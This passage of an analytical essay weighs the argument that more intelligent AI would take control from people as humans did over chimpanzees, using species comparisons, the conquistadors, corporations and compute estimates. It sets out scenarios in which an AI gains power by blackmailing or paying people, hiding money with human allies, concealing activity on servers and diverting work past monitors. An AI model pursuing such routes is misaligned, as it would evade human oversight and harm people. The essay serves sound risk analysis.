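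Grace concedes that AI systems can probably get most of what they need from the written record. Today's models already learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people both at using the written record and at coordinating. AI could then be in a better position if human power comes from culture than if it comes from individual intelligence.

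Not all knowledge is in text. People pick up habits by living with others, and a factory's owner benefits from the ideas of the engineers who designed it, even if the owner can't explain them. Franklin's men died even though their ships carried well over a thousand books. Grace thinks AIs could also learn from people and objects, but only if people give them the same opportunities.

Large numbers of copies may also be less useful than they sound. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes α zero, so nothing is lost, but it also makes β zero, so nothing improves. AIs would have to get new ideas from deliberate research instead of lucky mistakes. A million copies of one model, trained on the same texts, might all try the same approach. The partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment probably did best because they could explore different paths before comparing results. Developers could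 give copies different tasks and information for the same reason, but Epoch AI found that current models tend to reuse existing ideas, which suggests that this would not be enough by itself.

Power in a society also depends on what the society lets its members do. Grace points out that someone's influence varies enormously with whether they have a job, a vote or a high office, and that people may choose not to give AIs these things. An AI that works for a company will usually sell its ideas to the rest of the economy, so everyone benefits and the AI builds up no secret store of better technology. It probably won't receive wages, so the money will go to its owners. Grace sees these as reasons to expect that AIs of roughly human ability would not take over quickly, though she allows that they might gain power in the long run as they become more capable. Chollet's reassurance that AI will simply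 become part of civilisation doesn't rule this out either. If AIs eventually do most of the research and make most of the decisions, civilisation could keep solving problems and growing more powerful while people have less and less say in what it does.

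## Whether one case supports a general rule

Only one species has ever taken control of the Earth, whether its brains or its culture contributed more. If the more intelligent side generally ends up in control, the same should be true in the many other cases that can be checked, including other pairs of species, differences in intelligence among people, small armies that conquered empires, and corporations that can do things no single person could.

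### Leopards, gnats and Neanderthals

The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares chimpanzees with less intelligent animals instead of with humans. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards, which are presumably less intelligent. They don't control these cats or reshape the land to keep them away, and the cats sometimes kill them. The essay finds no general pattern of smarter animals wiping out dangerous rivals or controlling their habitats. Grace similarly notes that elephants do not rule over gnats, and she doubts that elephants even control their environment more than gnats do. Her doubt goes a little far, since elephants knock down trees and dig for water, but beavers and termites are much less intelligent and change their surroundings at least as much.

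Suppose the rule is that the more intelligent species dominates in 90% of pairs, and the alternative is that it does so in 10%. Each pair in which the more intelligent species does not dominate then divides the odds in favour of the rule by nine, so two such pairs turn even odds into 1 to 81. But a supporter of the second species argument can drop this rule and claim that intelligence brings control only above a threshold, which humans have passed and chimpanzees and elephants have not. Pairs of species below the threshold are then not evidence for or against the argument.

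The essay also arrives at something like a threshold, a qualitative difference between humans and all other animals. It leaves open whether a similar divide will separate humans from future AI, and finds no reason to be, say, 90% confident that one will. Its readers suggested several explanations for the human threshold, including accumulated knowledge, shelters with stored food, and weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws. If weapons made the difference, an AI would need better ones than people already have. If accumulating knowledge did, Vinding's objection applies, because he thinks that step can happen only once. Nobody can tell from a single crossing which explanation is right, let alone whether there is another threshold beyond it.

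In his 2013 report on intelligence explosions, Yudkowsky tries to draw a more general conclusion from the human case. He points out that none of the millions of poisonous species has taken over the whole "poison niche" by having far better poison than its nearest competitor. Intelligence is different, because one species is far ahead. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to evolve than the last, he would expect other species to be catching up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have developed a simple form of language while humans were developing complicated grammar.

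However, humans did have close competitors until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and probably made fire, and they died out about 40,000 years ago, soon after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. Humans may be so far ahead of other species partly because their closest competitors died out. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference about how hard the improvements were. Neanderthals are also a more worrying example for the second species argument than chimpanzees, although nobody knows whether our ancestors were more intelligent than Neanderthals or how much they contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

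Even rivals that want the same things don't always fight to the finish. A reader of the essay illustrates this with the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals so often back down. Two animals want something worth V to each. A "hawk" always fights, and a "dove" gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs it C. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a share of hawks equal to

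V/C.

With V = 2 and C = 10, only 20% are hawks. Aggression stops paying once hawks meet each other too often.

The result assumes that both sides can harm each other equally. An animal that could win every fight without injury would do best to fight every time. Chimpanzees pose hardly any risk to the people who clear their forest, so the game does not describe that relationship well. It would describe people's relationship with AI only as long as people could still seriously harm the AI in a conflict.

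The same reader notes that a less intelligent player can sometimes win. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces a rational opponent to swerve. This is an exception to the rule that the smarter side wins, though an AI might be able to make such commitments too.

### Intelligence and success among people

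People differ in intelligence, money, office and influence, so it should be possible to measure how much intelligence contributes to the other three. Grace thinks the contribution is small. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent, but the two groups overlap heavily. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace also observes that many people who become very successful through their minds are writers, actors or comedians, who display their intelligence rather than using it to make decisions.

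Larger studies support a moderate effect. *Social-Demographic Indicators, Cognitive Ability, Personality Traits, and Region as Independent Predictors*, which uses a large survey of British households, finds correlations of 0.13 to 0.31 between four measures of intelligence and the status of people's occupations. Squaring these correlations shows that between 2% and 10% of the variation in status goes along with intelligence, depending on the measure. Numerical ability correlated more than twice as strongly with income as verbal ability did.

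Researchers disagree about how ability relates to success at the very top. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Wages rose strongly with ability overall, but above €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (LiU, 2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to their ability.

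Data from Finland and Norway suggest the opposite. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö's *Steeper at the Top*, whose summary Cowen (2024) quotes in *IQ matters more at the very top*, covers more than 350,000 men in each country. Men in the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men in the middle, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than those at the bottom. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, also reports that the relationship between ability and earnings was steepest among the highest earners, almost none of whom had very low scores. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds the same steepening in both the earnings of men with a given ability and the ability of men with given earnings.

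These studies disagree about the slope but broadly agree that the best-paid men in all three countries score, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean. Roughly one man in six scores at least that high. Among a million men, that is about 160,000, while only 10,000 can be in the top 1% of earners. At least 150,000 men are therefore as clever as a typical top earner without being one. Top earners are often quite intelligent, but that much intelligence is clearly not enough to make a man a top earner.

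Yudkowsky's usual reply is that people are too alike for such comparisons to tell us much. Grace rejects this because people differ enormously in skills such as chess, but the reply has a sound statistical basis. Suppose success is the sum of intelligence and everything else, including money, family and luck, and that everything else has three times the standard deviation of intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and success is then 1/√(1 + 3²), or 0.32, close to the highest British figure for occupation. The table shows how likely the more intelligent of two people is to do better when their other circumstances are a matter of chance. The difference in intelligence is measured in human standard deviations.

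| Lead in intelligence | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with near-certain victory for a mind that is far enough ahead. But the calculation assumes that each extra unit of intelligence helps as much as the last, and the Nordic studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether that is true even among high earners. The calculation also implies that a small lead is not enough. A mind that is one or two standard deviations ahead, which is a large difference between people, would win only slightly more than half the time.

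### How a few hundred Spaniards conquered two empires

Grace separates two claims that the argument for AI risk tends to treat as one. The first is that whoever has more control today will have an even larger share tomorrow, and the second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even from an opponent who starts with more of everything else. She knows of no good reason to believe that either is true in general. Historical examples of people who started with very little and took control from far larger powers would make the second claim easier to believe.

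Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for AI Impacts, that one case does support a general rule. He was responding to people who think an AI in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world.

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army.

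In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and started a general uprising. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had struck, and the emperor, Atahualpa, had just beaten his brother in a civil war. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. He gave the Incas orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and joined some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not win the city back. The Spaniards did not dominate the whole region until 1572.

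Kokotajlo's third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and is useful for separating the possible causes.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Yes | Yes | No |
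| Enemies with gunpowder | No | No | Yes |

All three conquerors had local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 99% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan was not Spanish. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), he describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. The conquerors thus escalated by gaining people instead of tools. Cortés's force grew between 160- and 400-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months, despite a disastrous retreat. Kokotajlo says he would have expected the conquistadors, given their assets, to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they took empires about ten thousand times their size.

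The Spaniards' allies had their own aims. In the discussion after the talk, one participant cites a historian's account of mutually hostile peoples looking for partners against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans were fighting the Aztecs before any Spaniard arrived, and they kept a favoured status after the conquest. One could almost describe the war as a Mexican uprising in which the smallest ally ended up in charge. Kokotajlo suggests a similar case for AI, in which people with AI advisers fight people without them, and afterwards the advisers turn out to be in charge.

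How much disease contributed to the success is still disputed. Smallpox killed people on every side, including Cortés's allies, and according to Kokotajlo it arrived only with the force sent to arrest him. By then Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage. Even if disease had removed nine tenths of an empire's strength, odds of ten thousand to one would have fallen only to a thousand to one. But losing most of its officials and commanders could weaken an empire by much more than nine tenths, because few people would be left to give orders. Afonso's success is the best evidence that disease was not essential, since he had no epidemic to help him. But he was trying only to hold ports, a much smaller task than governing Mexico.

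Steel and horses mattered, but they didn't make the Spaniards invincible. Many of Cortés's men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and their guns took about two minutes to reload. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did.

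Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was diplomatic and strategic cunning, which came largely from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Incas had never dealt with anyone like the Spaniards. The history of southern Chile fits this explanation. The Mapuche there had time to learn how the Spaniards fought, adopted horses, and held the invaders off for more than two centuries.

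The conquests are good evidence that a group can start with very small resources and gain control of a much larger one, without godlike technology and while fighting among themselves. They don't support the claim that intelligence was the cause, because Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas had the same kind of human brain, and the winners had better weapons, more experience of strangers and immunity to some deadly diseases. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might do for it what experience did for Cortés. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that we can't test using the conquests.

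It is also hard to say how often such a gamble succeeds. Kokotajlo denies choosing only the successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He also predicted a third case before he looked for one and found Afonso. But someone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. His own conclusion, that such conquests are "occasionally possible", is about as strong as the evidence allows.

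### The comparison with corporations

Grace takes the standard argument for AI risk and replaces "superhuman AI" with "corporation" throughout. A large company can design an airliner, which nobody could do alone, and its goals, such as profit, differ from humanity's. Nearly every step of the argument still seems to work, including the one where the smarter party gathers power until it controls the future. Since few people expect corporations to end the human race, she concludes that the argument proves too much.

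Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or leave, and corporations may not be intelligent or consistent enough to be dangerous. Grace accepts that any of these differences from AI might explain why corporations have not taken over. She says the argument about AI should then mention them, because being more capable than one person and having different goals is evidently not enough for a takeover.

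Yudkowsky's view that human brains combine inefficiently is a reason to doubt that corporations are very intelligent. He says in his report that without any waste, the world's seven billion people would have been at least as capable as seven billion telepathic copies of von Neumann, whose brain was not visibly larger than average. They plainly were not, because people have to put their thoughts into words, spend decades at school and lose good ideas in bureaucracies. On this view, a company can do far more work than one person and work on many problems at once, but it doesn't think much better than its best employees.

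Corporations also have a less reassuring record than the comparison implies. The English East India Company won the battle of Plassey in 1757 after its officer Robert Clive persuaded the enemy commander to hold back most of his army. Eight years later the company had the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it went on to rule much of India with a private army. It took control of tens of millions of people who were no less intelligent than its directors. The British state, which was stronger, eventually took its power away. Corporations have so far stayed under some control partly because governments can take away their power and because they can't function without people, and neither condition is certain to hold for AI.

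### Who is in a position to ask

People who wonder whether intelligence leads to control naturally look at their own species. But only a species that has built computers is likely to worry about AI, and a species can hardly build computers without first gaining a good deal of control over its planet. So even if intelligent species usually stay powerless, any species discussing this question would probably be an exception.

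Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this kind of problem, called an observation selection effect, in a related argument. Some philosophers reason that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. But every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

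The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose it starts out equally likely that a species as intelligent as ours usually gains control of its planet (90% of the time) or that it does so only in rare conditions (1%). The figures in the second row of the table are guesses, but any plausible figures would be close to 100%.

| What is the chance that a species controls its planet? | Usually | Rarely | Ratio |
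|---|---|---|---|
| Any species as intelligent as ours | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| A species whose members worry about AI | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |

Someone who ignored the selection effect would multiply the odds that intelligence usually brings control by 90 and become 99% sure of it, while taking the effect into account would multiply those odds by only 1.04 and leave them 51% sure. Human dominance on its own may therefore be very weak evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

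Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for whichever hypothesis implies more observers like you. If intelligence usually brings control, there should be about 90 times as many species asking about AI, so the factor of 90 returns. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to this assumption because it settles such questions almost before anyone has looked at the evidence.

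The timing of human evolution provides some evidence despite the selection effect. In section 3.8 of his report, Yudkowsky imagines many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Hardly anyone succeeds, but those who do will have spent about as long on the hardest locks as on the easier ones, because they had to open all five within five hours. A simpler version has two locks. One takes any time up to 200 hours with equal probability, and the other any time up to 20. The chance of opening a lock within a particular six-minute period is 1 in 2,000 for the harder one and 1 in 200 for the easier one. The chance of opening both at particular times is therefore 1 in 400,000, whichever lock took longer.

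If evolution had to get through several steps that each normally take longer than a planet has, the lucky planets should likewise find these steps spread fairly evenly over their history. Suppose there were five, and that Earth can support life for about 5 billion years. The chance that a given one of them took 4 million years or less, roughly the time from early two-legged apes to us, is

1 − (1 − 0.004/5)⁵,

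or about 0.4%. Yudkowsky concludes that this interval is too short to be a plausible hard step. The origin of life or of animals with many cells might have needed extraordinary luck, but going from an ape's mind to a human one probably did not. He adds that a step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers, who easily made the wheels that evolution almost never produced.

This gives the second species argument only limited support. The lockpicking argument applies to events that a species has to wait for. Since humans went from the first *Homo sapiens* to industry in only 300,000 years, they probably didn't have to wait for an astronomically unlikely event. But the rare conditions, such as hands that could grip, dry land on which to make fire, or ores near the surface, might have been in place from the start. Humans would then have gained control quickly, even though an equally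 intelligent species without those conditions might never gain it. So we can't tell from the timing whether intelligence alone is enough.

Better evidence would come from species whose success or failure did not affect whether humans would exist to ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Crows, octopuses and elephants all became clever independently of apes, which suggests that a fair amount of intelligence is not a fluke, but none of them controls much of the world. The argument would also be stronger if success rose steadily with intelligence across species. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues found that bird species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves when people released them in new places. This shows a benefit of intelligence across many species rather than one, but the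 benefit is survival in a new environment, which is far short of control over it.

The most direct test would be to give minds of different ability the same resources and measure what each gained. People can run this test with AI systems but not with species.

### Chimpanzees or golden retrievers

Even a fair reading of the human case doesn't explain why it should be the model for AI. LawAI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies people have used for AI and describes how the choice of analogy has influenced technology law and policy. With so many available, a writer can pick one that already assumes the conclusion they want.

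It is especially easy to choose an animal that suits the conclusion one wants. Ajeya Cotra once repeated a comparison between developing an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but might tear off your face when it grows up. A critic can reply that people also raise golden retrievers, which almost never do this. Very few species are domesticated, so a randomly chosen animal would be more like the chimpanzee, but developers don't choose AI systems at random. They train them to be helpful and withdraw some that behave badly, which is more like breeding dogs than adopting a wild ape. Neither comparison shows whether that training will still work on a system more intelligent than its trainers.

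In Cotra's comparison the chimpanzee represents the AI, while in the second species argument chimpanzees represent people. Dogs could also represent people. They live under the control of a more intelligent species, and there are at least 700 million of them, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees or wolves. Losing control has not been a disaster for dogs in the way it has for chimpanzees. But people decide which dogs may breed, and have bred some to have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. If the dog is the better model, people under AI might be safe and well fed but would not be in charge.

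Some species of very different intelligence help each other. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Such arrangements last while each side has something the other can't get more easily elsewhere. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after people replaced most of them with tractors, cars and lorries. Mutual benefit is therefore an alternative to conflict, but people could rely on it only if AI kept needing something from them.

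Most pairs of species are indifferent to each other, like Grace's elephants and gnats. Indifference does no harm when they need different things, but it can be deadly when they compete for resources, as in MIRI's argument about AI, or happen to be in the same place. For example, ships kill North Atlantic right whales, though hardly anyone wants to hurt them.

### Possible and likely

People who use the chimpanzee comparison can answer these objections by claiming only that it shows what is possible, which takes just one case. Humans started with sticks and stones and now decide the fate of their closest relatives. That disproves the claim that nothing of the kind can ever happen, even if the example was chosen because it fits the argument.

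This defence works for a modest conclusion, but some people who use the comparison are very confident. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Showing that this outcome is possible does not establish that it is probable.

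Yudkowsky holds his critics to this standard. In the 2013 report he considers the suggestion that engineers might take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He agrees this could happen but says one must "distinguish possibility from probability", and that a specific complication without evidence is unlikely. A critic could raise the same objection to the assumption that another threshold lies just above human intelligence, since the evidence for it is one threshold somewhere below human intelligence.

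High confidence in the whole argument requires even higher confidence in each premise. Of the five premises, hardly anyone disputes that humans control the Earth and chimpanzees do not. If each of the other four had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To be 95% confident in all four, one would need to be almost 99% confident in each. This calculation doesn't include any premise about the AI's goals.

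Yudkowsky has other grounds for his forecast, particularly the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals, and a catastrophe could happen even if some of these premises were false. So the 41% is not an estimate of the risk, but it does mean that his confidence has to come mostly from those other arguments. Despite her objections, Grace still considers the risk of human extinction from AI a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

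Carlsmith's one-line version, that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, does better on this test because its conclusion is only that care is warranted. Justifying care still takes more than the bare possibility of disaster, since nobody can prepare for every possible disaster, but the probability can be far below 95%. People insure their houses against fires they think will probably never happen, and a chimpanzee that thought inventing humans had a one-in-ten chance of going badly would have had good reason to wait.

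## How an AI could gain physical means, and what would limit it

The fourth premise is that a lack of physical means is no lasting barrier. It is based on the example of humans, who started with hands and made nearly all their other tools. An AI would start without hands, but people have already built furnaces, chip factories and rockets. How much these would help the AI depends on whether it could get people to let it use them.

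### What an AI would start with

| | Early humans | An AI |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Hands, legs and eyes | None, apart from machines it can operate |
| Knowledge | What a small group could remember | Much of what people have written down |
| Getting a tool | Make it | Buy it, rent it or pay someone to make it |
| Adding a skilled member | About 20 years | The time it takes to start another copy |
| Owners of what it needs | Other small groups, or nobody | People, companies and states |

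Humans expanded their physical means mostly by making things, as when early humans had to make their own sharp edges. An AI could expand its means considerably by trading, for example by ordering a copper part it needed.

Software also works faster than people do, and an AI could make many copies of itself almost at once, all working towards the same goal without breaks. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think these advantages would be enough even for an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human".

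Almost everything an AI would need already belongs to someone. Owners can refuse to sell, ask who is buying, or switch off a server. Chimpanzees had no such control over the materials our ancestors used. People also understand what an intelligent opponent might do, and they have AI tools of their own.

### From an internet connection to factories

Yudkowsky's 2013 report sketches a very fast route. An AI first improves itself with software changes and with computing power that it rents or steals. By the time these quick gains run out, it can solve hard scientific problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. It then orders laboratory services over the internet, uses the results to build microscopic manufacturing equipment, and uses that equipment to make much faster computers.

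AI can now predict protein structures, which is one step in Yudkowsky's scenario, but the rest of the scenario has not happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for making these predictions, among the AI tools that could transform a research field. AlphaFold won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, but it is a specialised program. Researchers have had its predictions for years and still cannot build the microscopic factories Yudkowsky describes. This does not refute the scenario, because AlphaFold was not designed to build such factories, but it does suggest that predicting protein structures was one of the easier steps.

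Yudkowsky also describes a milder scenario, which he roughly attributes to Robin Hanson. In it, any single AI is small compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so AIs gain means gradually by doing a growing share of the world's work. The economy might still eventually double in anywhere from a month to a year, but people would have some chance to react.

The steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book depend less on new science. In their scenario, an AI first gets people to act for it by paying or blackmailing them. It could gain more leverage by breaking into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually it controls machinery and robots directly. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome an "easy call", but they don't claim to know the exact route because they consider such details "hard calls".

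Even if people can't predict an AI's moves, they can name things that nearly every plan would need, such as electricity, computers and someone or something to do physical work. Restricting access to these would also hinder plans that nobody has thought of.

### Money, helpers and machines

Earning money looks like the easiest step, because companies already sell what AI produces. But as Grace objected, the money goes to the AI's owners. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested a way round this in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Human allies could hold money and property for an AI, so officials would see only a person's business. The AI would then depend on its allies' honesty, because it could hardly sue one who kept the money.

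To find allies, an AI would have to overcome people's suspicion. Grace imagines a future in which AIs are very persuasive and there is a constant risk that people will hand them power, but the AIs fail because most people understand what they are after. An AI would not have to persuade most people, however. It could find more helpers by asking more people, though this would also make it harder to stay hidden. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI that was acting without permission. An AI that asked 50,000 people would find about five helpers, but if one in a hundred of the others told the authorities, it would also cause about 500 reports.

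An AI could hire people without telling them whom they were working for. It would need no unusual power of persuasion, because someone who does an ordinary job for ordinary pay is not acting against their own interests. This works less well for purchases that sellers check carefully, such as those of dangerous materials.

An AI's control of machines would depend on what people connected to it. Grace thinks people may refuse such access, but Karnofsky expects them to grant it because using AI is profitable. He thinks companies will let AIs take part in high-level decisions and run large numbers of cars and robots, and that armies may let them operate drones. In that case, an AI would not have to gain physical means starting with only an internet connection.

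Karnofsky adds that holding back could be even more dangerous. If people ran very few AIs, there would be a great deal of computing power that a single escaped AI could rent or steal to run more copies of itself. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." This is a problem for a policy that restricts AIs but not computers. A policy that also controlled who could rent large amounts of computing power would leave much less of it available to an escaped AI.

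The last step, building infrastructure, takes the longest. A chip factory takes years to build and depends on thousands of suppliers. Until an AI had robots that could mine, build and repair, it would need people to keep its electricity on, so a disaster for people would also be a disaster for the AI. It could wait. Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. Meanwhile, people would go on building the robots for their own reasons. But waiting would give people more time to notice what the AI was planning or to replace it with another model.

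### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's main argument does not require an AI more intelligent than people. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, just as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than running it costs a user. Drawing on a report by Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computing could then run a single copy for

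10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to 317 million copies working for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison, that is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

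Karnofsky chose these figures to fit an AI arriving around 2036, and the number of copies depends heavily on them. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 32 million copies instead of 317 million. That would still be an enormous workforce, so the argument still holds if the estimate is too high by a factor of ten.

It is less clear how much of this work would go towards taking control. Grace points out that most AIs might spend most of their time on the tasks people gave them. If Karnofsky's copies secretly spent 1% of their time on a plan of their own, they would do the work of about 3 million full-time people, still more than the US armed forces. If they could divert only one part in 100,000 of their time without anyone noticing, they would do the work of about 3,000. How well people monitor AIs could therefore matter more than the number of AIs.

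Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by imagining a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He says we should worry about them, and that seems right. But the comparison leaves out the most important limit on AIs, which is that we could switch them off, because they would run on computers in our buildings, at least at first.

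He expects a large population of AIs to find a way around this, either by getting allies to set up servers for them or by hiding their activity on a company's own servers. With enough weapons and allies, they might become as risky to attack as a small country. He admits that this part is speculative. It also relies on his assumption, made for the sake of argument, that AIs all over the world would cooperate against people.

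### Defenders who also have AI

Grace argues that we should compare an AI with people who have the latest AI tools. She writes that an AI artist working without supervision would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the most advanced AIs, the AIs may never have an overwhelming lead.

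Grace allows that an independent AI would keep some advantages over people with tools. There might be no tool that matches what the AI can do, and an AI that knows the final goal can take it into account at every step. It can also use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may do it all day while shopping, but the skill gives them little advantage when buying a house, because anyone would take the time to find a calculator. She therefore expects AIs to do best in fast-changing situations and people with tools to do nearly as well on large, slow projects such as advanced science. If she is right, people would be most at risk in contests where seconds matter, such as attacks on computer networks.

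Better attacks also lead to better defences. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as they did before. But attack and defence are not always evenly matched. If an organisation has 100 systems and each independently has a 99% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them resist is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker who needs only one to fail therefore has about a 63% chance of success. Breaking into one system still falls far short of controlling a country, and defenders can isolate their most important systems.

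Karnofsky doubts that this balance would protect people, because the AIs that defenders relied on might side with the attackers. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of people. This objection is serious if most defenders use copies of the same model, but weaker if they use AIs with different goals, which would have no obvious reason to trust each other.

People might be able to prevent a takeover by making it unattractive to an AI, which is easier than making it impossible. Grace observes that taking over the world would help with almost any human goal, even finding romance, but that it is so difficult and expensive that nobody with such a goal seriously considers it. An AI might likewise find it easier to get what it wanted by cooperating. But the difficulty and expense might not deter an AI whose goals could use almost unlimited resources, or one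 that expected people to shut it down even if it cooperated.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence confuses being able to do something with being in a position to do it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It proposes splitting intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is how well a system can do tasks, and power is the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep most of the power as AI becomes more capable, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

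Human history gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. The explorers' stories and the late growth of industry suggest that people gained most of their power through tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also count AI among those tools, so they expect better AI to make people more capable too.

In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they said little about AI that improves itself. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm does not give an AI a password or a legal right to own land. They say that these limits "are (and should be)" external, so their view is partly a recommendation, and the limits will last only if people maintain them.

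The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it does not settle whether capability leads to power. A system can also be good or bad at gaining access. Early humans gained power by using their abilities, without anyone giving it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people can refuse an AI, whereas nobody was in a position to refuse early humans. The disagreement is then about how firmly people will refuse when giving an AI more access is profitable and their competitors are already doing it.

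Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI does not look particularly hard. *AI is not normal technology* says the view that AI is just a new tool, controllable without technical breakthroughs, is deeply wrong. Yet it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be correct for other reasons, and argues that slowing down work on defences would be especially dangerous.

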